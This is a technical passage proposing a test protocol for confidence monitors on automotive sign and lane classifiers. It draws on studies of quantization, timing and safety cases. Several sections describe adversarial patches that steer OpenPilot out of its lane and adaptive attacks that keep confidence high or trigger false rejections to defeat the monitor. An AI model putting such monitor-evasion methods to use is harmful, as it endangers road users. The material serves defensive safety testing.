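Tracking confidence over time has helped against a physical attack in a different driving task, keeping a car in its lane. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The attack is a patch on the road that looks like dirt and makes the system steer out of the lane. OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch, but stayed fairly stable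 on normal roads and with patterns that didn't affect the steering.

OpenPilot already used this confidence, but in a way that helped the attack. It steers by a weighted average of the two detected lane lines and a predicted path, and it gives the path more weight when its confidence in the lines falls. The patch had bent the predicted path too, so OpenPilot shifted weight to another corrupted output of the same network.

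Jiao and colleagues instead used the drop in confidence as a warning. When confidence falls below a threshold, their version estimates how uncertain each lane point is, partly from 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes, plans a path within more cautious lane boundaries, and slows the car. For the lane lines, it uses the most confident result from the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds.

In a simulator, the original system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. The modified one drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. In a separate test based on recorded highway images, the reduction was about 67%. The modified system also kept to the centre of the lane without a patch, but Jiao and colleagues do not report how often it raises false alarms, which matters because the system brakes at each one.

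The attack was designed to change the steering, but not to keep confidence high. An attacker who did both could prevent the alarm or make an attacked frame the most confident of the seven. The stored frames also give only brief protection, because the car would soon have only attacked frames to choose from. At the test speed of 20 metres per second, it covers 7 metres in 0.35 seconds, while the patch in one experiment was 96 metres long.

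## A test protocol for real-time use

Jiao and colleagues' lane-centring test did not include attacks on the alarm itself, and the traffic sign tests have similar gaps. No test described so far combines bad weather, foreign signs, adaptive attacks and timing measurements on a vehicle's own computer, so a carmaker has to assemble a test from several sources.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed a common framework for comparing monitors, which they call supervisors. It has six test cases, each with a set of ordinary images and a set of outliers to reject. Two cases use simulated motorway driving in sunshine, with fog or city streets as the outliers, and two use real daylight driving, with rain or night as the outliers. Every supervisor has to monitor the same classifier. One of the seven measures is the coverage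 at which accepted answers are as accurate as the classifier was without outliers. A carmaker can use this to estimate how often the fallback would run.

The framework counts every answer on an outlier as wrong, so a monitor loses points for accepting a correct classification of a foggy image. Weiss and Tonella avoid this by checking whether each accepted answer is right. Neither framework includes attacked images. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022) that no fixed test set can justify confidence that a system will withstand an adversary, because the adversary will look for weaknesses in the particular defense it faces.

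The protocol below combines these ideas with steps that follow from the evidence in earlier sections. Steps marked "Inferred" do not appear in any of the three frameworks.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the fallback and the cost of each error | The right threshold depends on both | Published |
| 2. Convert the classifier for the vehicle's chip and freeze it | Conversion can change answers and scores | Inferred |
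| 3. Set the threshold on ordinary images only | Examples of failure never cover everything a car may meet | Published |
| 4. Do the same for the plain softmax score | Costlier scores often fail to beat it | Published |
| 5. Test every corruption at every severity | An average can hide a failure in heavy fog | Corruption tests published, separate reporting inferred |
| 6. Test near and far unknown classes | Far ones are much easier to reject | Unknown classes published, the split inferred |
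| 7. Attack the predicted class over a range of ε | Confidence can fall and then recover | Inferred |
| 8. Attack the confidence score in both directions | Either direction can make the car mishandle a sign | A new search for each monitor published, both directions inferred |
| 9. Time the slowest frames on the vehicle's computer | A score that arrives late is useless | Inferred from timing studies of other driving software |
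| 10. Collect enough independent signs | A small test without failures proves little | Standard statistics |
| 11. Drive the complete system in a simulator | Scores on single images leave out the consequences | Published |

### The fallback and the cost of each error

Henriksson and colleagues recommend a fallback without machine learning, because engineers can test and certify it by conventional methods. For example, the car could use the limit stored in its map after rejecting a speed limit sign, and slow down after rejecting a possible stop sign. The fallback has to be safe even if it runs at every sign, because an underconfidence attack may cause this.

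Suppose that acting on a misread sign costs $w$ and each use of the fallback costs $f$. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, monitor A accepted 18 errors and rejected 100 answers, while monitor B accepted 3 errors and rejected 700. The total costs are

$$\text{A: } 18w + 100f \qquad \text{B: } 3w + 700f$$

B is better only if a misread sign is more than 40 times as bad as a fallback. That is plausible if the car just slows down slightly as its fallback, but much less plausible if it hands control to the driver each time. A carmaker would also want different values of $w$ for different mistakes, since reading "30" as "80" is more dangerous than the reverse.

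Timing also affects how much harm an error causes. Molina-Markham and colleagues rated an altered stop sign as most harmful if the car missed the sign and gave no alert, less harmful if the alert came too late for safe braking, and least harmful if it only caused a needless alert. The protocol should count late alerts separately, because a test on single images cannot detect them.

At 50 km/h, a car braking at a moderate 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. If the classifier can first read a stop sign at 40 metres, the system has roughly 8 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, to decide. Edge-TSR takes a reading on every third frame and needs at least three agreeing readings to lock a label. At 30 frames a second, the third reading comes 0.2 seconds after the first, even if the computer never falls behind.

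### The version that runs in the car

Engineers usually train a classifier with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then convert it to 8-bit integers (INT8), which take a quarter of the memory and run faster on suitable chips. The conversion rounds each weight and activation to one of 256 levels.

In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) trained object detectors on 70,000 driving images and then converted them. Before conversion, 72% of detections were correct for both a large detector and a small one trained to imitate it. After conversion, the figure fell to 55% for the large detector and rose to 75% for the small one, a difference that a test on the original versions would not have shown.

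Checking accuracy after conversion is not enough either. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) converted four breast X-ray classifiers. One of them, a Wide ResNet-50, lost only one percentage point of accuracy, but its AUC for telling malignant growths from benign ones fell from 0.78 to 0.72.

They also looked for signs that a converted model was wrong. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 17 points lower in the least confident quarter of cases than in the rest, and 30 points lower in the quarter where the converted and original models disagreed most. A carmaker could run both models on a test bench to find which signs conversion affects, though running both in a car would defeat the purpose of converting.

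Two INT8 chips can also classify the same image differently. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one converted ResNet-50 on several processors with identical rounding settings. Processors with different integer routines gave different top classes for 35 to 42 of 1,000 general photographs, although overall accuracy stayed the same. The full-precision versions gave the same top class for all 1,000. On a Qualcomm chip, the vendor's software did not use the supplied rounding settings, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Shin tested only one unit of each device. A sign classifier with 99% accuracy has fewer borderline images, so fewer of its answers should change, but a monitor is meant to catch errors on those images.

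Conversion does not always make confidence worse. In models that combine images and text, its effect on calibration depends heavily on the training data (*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, 2025). Because it is hard to predict whether calibration will improve or worsen, the threshold has to be set on the converted model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends the same for language models.

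### A threshold from ordinary images

Weiss and Tonella's rule sets the threshold to reject a chosen share, such as 10%, of the correct answers on held-out images. It uses no examples of failure, so it does not depend on failures collected beforehand, which cannot represent all the conditions in which the classifier will fail.

Their published coverage and accuracy for European traffic signs can be used to calculate how well such a threshold carries over to corrupted images. With the 10% target, the softmax monitor rejected about 10% of the correct answers on ordinary test images, as intended, and about 14% on corrupted ones. With a 1% target, it rejected about 1% and 3%. At the 10% target, the monitor kept the remaining error rate at about 2% on the corrupted images by running the fallback more often, which reduced coverage from 75% to 70%. However, these corruptions were mild, lowering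 the classifier's accuracy without a monitor only from 81% to 79%. On harder general images, Jaeger and colleagues found that fixed thresholds let through more errors than intended.

Testers should set a separate threshold for the plain softmax score by the same rule. Both monitors then reject the same share of correct answers on ordinary images, so any difference in fog or under attack comes from the scores, not a badly chosen threshold. The LAAS comparison could not separate the effect of the score from that of the threshold. On a low-precision chip, testers also have to check the softmax score for ties caused by rounding.

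### Separate results for each condition

The threshold stays fixed from this point on. A tester who adjusts it after seeing the fog results no longer knows how the monitor will perform in untested conditions.

For corrupted images, the testers check each answer against the sign's true class and report coverage and remaining error at each severity. For unknown signs, they need a near group, such as Belgian signs from classes not shared with Germany, and a far group, such as roadside boards. Any answer for an unknown sign is wrong, so the remaining error rate equals the coverage.

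The next table uses invented figures to show why a pooled average is no substitute.

| Condition | Images | Coverage | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 9,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Heavy fog | 800 | 70% | 1% |
| Foreign signs | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Adaptive attack | 100 | 60% | 55% |
| All images pooled | 10,000 | 92% | 1.1% |

The monitor is almost useless against the attack, even though the pooled figures look respectable. Those figures also depend on how many images come from each group. With equal numbers in all four groups, the same monitor would have a remaining error rate of 24%.

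### Attacks over a range of budgets

Attacks on the predicted class should be run at several limits on pixel change, from a fraction of a brightness step to well beyond the usual 8, for example 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255. With a single limit, the testers might catch only the dip in confidence near a class boundary. The largest limits also check the attack program, because an attack that can change the image that much should nearly always succeed. If it does not, the program is probably faulty.

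The attacks on confidence then need three goals:

- raise the score of misread and unknown signs without changing the label
- lower the score of correctly read signs without changing the label
- change the label and keep the score above the threshold

For each goal, the testers should attack both the softmax score and the estimator's own formula, since Galil and El-Yaniv often found that attacking the softmax score did more damage. If the estimator uses random dropout or noisy copies, the attack has to average over many random draws. Rounding to integers leaves INT8 networks without useful gradients, so the testers can compute perturbations on the full-precision version and test them on the chip. They should also run an attack that relies only on querying the chip, in case the two versions behave differently.

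Molina-Markham and colleagues ran such a search against one protection in a driving simulator. The protection compares the outputs of two object detectors with the car's position and a map of stop signs, and alerts the driver if they conflict. The adversary could vary the strength of a printed perturbation and the sign's height and three angles. On some of the altered signs, the protection scored about the same as a dummy that never raised an alert, so a tester who happened to choose only those signs would have found little difference between the two.

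After 100 starting trials, an optimisation program ran another 150 to search for a setting that defeated the protection, and found none. At about an hour per simulation, the 250 trials took more than ten days. This gives some idea of the effort an attacker would need with that search method, but a better method could succeed sooner. A further test used printed copies of three of the altered signs and a real vehicle in a car park, and the real scores ranked the signs in the same order as the simulator did.

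### Time per frame

A camera at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.46 metres in that time. The confidence estimator shares those 33 milliseconds with detection, tracking and classification. On small onboard computers, it often shares the processor too. For this reason, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) compressed an out-of-domain detector for driving images in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*.

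In tests by Mishra and colleagues, Edge-TSR took about 20 milliseconds to classify each sign on a Jetson Orin Nano. In dense city traffic, frames that contained signs had 2.8 on average and as many as 11. When the system processed every frame, it ran at only 13.25 frames a second. The table multiplies the 20 milliseconds by the number of forward passes, as if the computer ran them one after another.

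| Estimator | Passes per sign | Time for 1 sign | Time for 11 signs | Distance covered at 50 km/h (11 signs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 1 | 20 ms | 220 ms | 3 m |
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 100 ms | 1,100 ms | 15 m |
| Original and 7 noisy copies | 8 | 160 ms | 1,760 ms | 24 m |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 | 400 ms | 4,400 ms | 61 m |

*GroupEnsemble* (2026) likewise describes this growth with the number of passes as often prohibitive for driving. The figures in the table are pessimistic, though, because Mishra and colleagues ran their networks at full precision without optimising them for the chip. In *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026), three smaller networks running at 16-bit precision on the same type of board took 3.2, 2.2 and 10.3 milliseconds per bird photograph, or 15.7 in total. Running all three on two signs per frame would leave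 less than 2 milliseconds for everything else. A production car may also have a slower chip. Mishra and colleagues compare the Jetson's nominal 67 trillion INT8 operations per second with 5 trillion for a chip typical of production sign recognition.

Running the copies as one batch saves time if the processor has spare capacity. With 11 signs and seven noisy copies of each, the batch holds 88 images, including the originals. The computer needs memory for all their activations at once, and no sign gets a score until the batch is finished. A timing test with one sign per frame would not show these effects.

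The networks themselves also take up memory. A ResNet-50 needs roughly 100 MB at full precision, so an ensemble of five takes about 500 MB of the 8 GB that the Jetson's main and graphics processors share. *TCUQ* (2025), which tests estimators on much smaller microcontrollers, lists an ensemble as "out of memory" if it does not fit. A vehicle test should do the same, because if it omitted the ensemble, readers would not know why.

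An average time doesn't show how long the slowest frames take. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) timed a ResNet-50 over 100,000 frames on several devices. The slowest frame took up to 4.4 times as long as the median on a Jetson Orin NX, and up to 23.6 times as long on a data-centre graphics processor. Every frame contained the same image, so the variation came from the device, for instance from heat or the operating system. On an FPGA, a chip that engineers configure for a fixed sequence of operations, the slowest frame took about 1.5 times as long as the median. If Edge-TSR's 20 milliseconds varied as much as the times on the Orin NX, a sign could occasionally take 88 milliseconds.

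A short test may not catch rare delays. In another test on the FPGA, with six networks' worth of work per frame, the median frame took 95.5 milliseconds against a deadline of 100. Between 0.03% and 0.15% of frames missed the deadline, and the share rose to 0.67% in a run that followed other activity on the computer.

Que and colleagues added a watchdog, a timer that publishes the previous output, marked as old, when the new one is late. In three runs of 100,000 frames, every output arrived no more than 10.2 milliseconds after the deadline. Reusing an old confidence score would be risky because it belongs to a different image. It is safer for a monitor to treat a late score as a rejection and include it in the coverage figures, so that the test doesn't overstate how well a slow estimator would work on the road.

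*SENTIL* (2026) is a good example of how to report real-time performance, although its monitor checks logical rules and not image confidence. The monitor ran on a real autonomous vehicle for two hours with a deadline of 11.76 milliseconds per cycle. Cycles took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 10.71 at the 99th percentile. The monitor missed no deadlines in 612,000 cycles, and its memory use stayed steady at 12.3 MB.

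### How many signs to test

Suppose a monitor faces $n$ independent signs and never lets the car act on a wrong reading. If the true rate of such failures is $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 signs without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 signs in total.

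The trials have to be independent. The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images but only about 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. If the system makes no errors on any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate per sign is about 0.7%. Treating every image as a separate trial would lower that bound to 0.024%, which is far too optimistic because errors persist from frame to frame. Similarly, adding 75 kinds of synthetic weather to one photograph does not create 75 independent trials.

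The claim also has to state whether the rate is per sign or per classifier error. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 signs is easier than showing that a monitor misses only 1 in 10,000 of the classifier's errors. Only the classifier's errors count as trials in the monitor's test, so a classifier that misreads 1% of signs would have to read about 3 million signs to produce 30,000 trials.

Each condition needs its own sample, since a test on 30,000 signs in clear weather is no evidence about performance in fog. A carmaker testing ten conditions needs about 53,000 signs for each, or 530,000 in total, to be 95% confident that all ten claims hold. Few public datasets are close to that size.

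No such bound applies to a new attack. The formula holds only if future signs come from the same source as the tested ones, but an attacker chooses signs because they defeat the monitor. Suppose one sticker design in a million does so. A test with 30,000 random designs would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can put it on every stop sign in a city. Molina-Markham and colleagues likewise write that a known effective attack is no longer a rare case. A tester can still bound how often one particular attack, with a stated budget and number of steps, succeeds on signs like those in the test. For attacks in general, the tester can only report how hard they searched for one that succeeds.

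### Dropout and ensembles in a driving simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests whether a driving network's uncertainty can warn that the car is about to crash or leave the road. A small network steers the simulated car directly from camera images, so the uncertainty is the variance of the predicted steering angle rather than of a class probability. The 265 failures came from extreme weather, moderate weather and deliberately faulty driving networks.

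A statistical distribution was fitted to the highest uncertainty in each short stretch of driving in sunny conditions. The threshold was the value that normal driving should rarely exceed. The table shows averages over the three groups of failures and over warning times of one to three seconds. SelfOracle measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas that influenced the network.

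| Method | Failures predicted | Warnings that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | about 105 times an ensemble's |

Ensembles clearly did best. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five predicted every failure, but only 42% of its warnings were correct. This contradicts Grewal and colleagues' statement that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. In moderate weather, the ensemble of five gave no false alarms when predicting one or two seconds ahead. Three seconds ahead, it predicted only 70% of the failures, and only 72% of its warnings were correct. The three-second result is probably the most relevant for a carmaker, because earlier work considered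 three seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph.

For each method, the detailed results use the false alarm setting that worked best on the failures. This gives up part of the benefit of setting the threshold from ordinary driving, and the rates may be lower if the setting is chosen in advance. None of the simulations included an attack.

The running times are weak evidence of how fast a sign classifier would run in a car, because Grewal and colleagues measured them on a desktop processor with all 16 threads working in parallel, and each steering network takes only 4.7 MB, about a twentieth the size of a ResNet-50. Even so, the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB of memory.

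A simulator test is still worth the effort because it shows what happens after an alarm. Testers can count late warnings, needless stops and accidents, and compare the consequences with those they wrote down in step 1. Recorded images can help them choose which systems to simulate. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), prediction errors weighted by uncertainty correlated with driving performance at 0.69 when the uncertainty came from dropout and 0.80 when it came from an ensemble. These correlations are too weak for recorded images to replace the simulator test.

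### Standards and the safety case

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, mainly covers faults in electronics and software. Que and colleagues note that it calls for evidence of worst-case timing, which an average cannot provide. Other parts of the standard are harder to apply. Henriksson and colleagues point out that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not transfer directly to a network whose behaviour comes from millions of weights.

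A car can misread a sign in fog even when its camera and computer are working as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Grewal and colleagues cite it for two causes of failure, unknown conditions outside the car and weaknesses inside the driving system. The tests with corrupted and unknown signs provide evidence about both. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

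A carmaker presents such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning, including one for a safety monitor. Each case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The templates also require "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim.

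For a sign monitor, one claim could be that the car acts on a wrong reading for fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs in fog. The evidence would be a test on 30,000 independent signs in fog with no failures. Possible defeaters are that the fog was synthetic, that the testers counted several frames of the same sign, or that the supplier has since updated the classifier. The carmaker would have to answer each with further evidence or narrow the claim.

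The safety case also needs to be maintained after the car is on sale. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the model's delay and its outputs over short periods to catch a sudden lighting failure, and over long periods to catch slow changes in the surroundings. Detecting such a change can lead the carmaker to retrain the model and update the safety case. Retraining a sign classifier changes its scores, so the carmaker would have to set a new threshold and repeat the tests from step 2 onwards.
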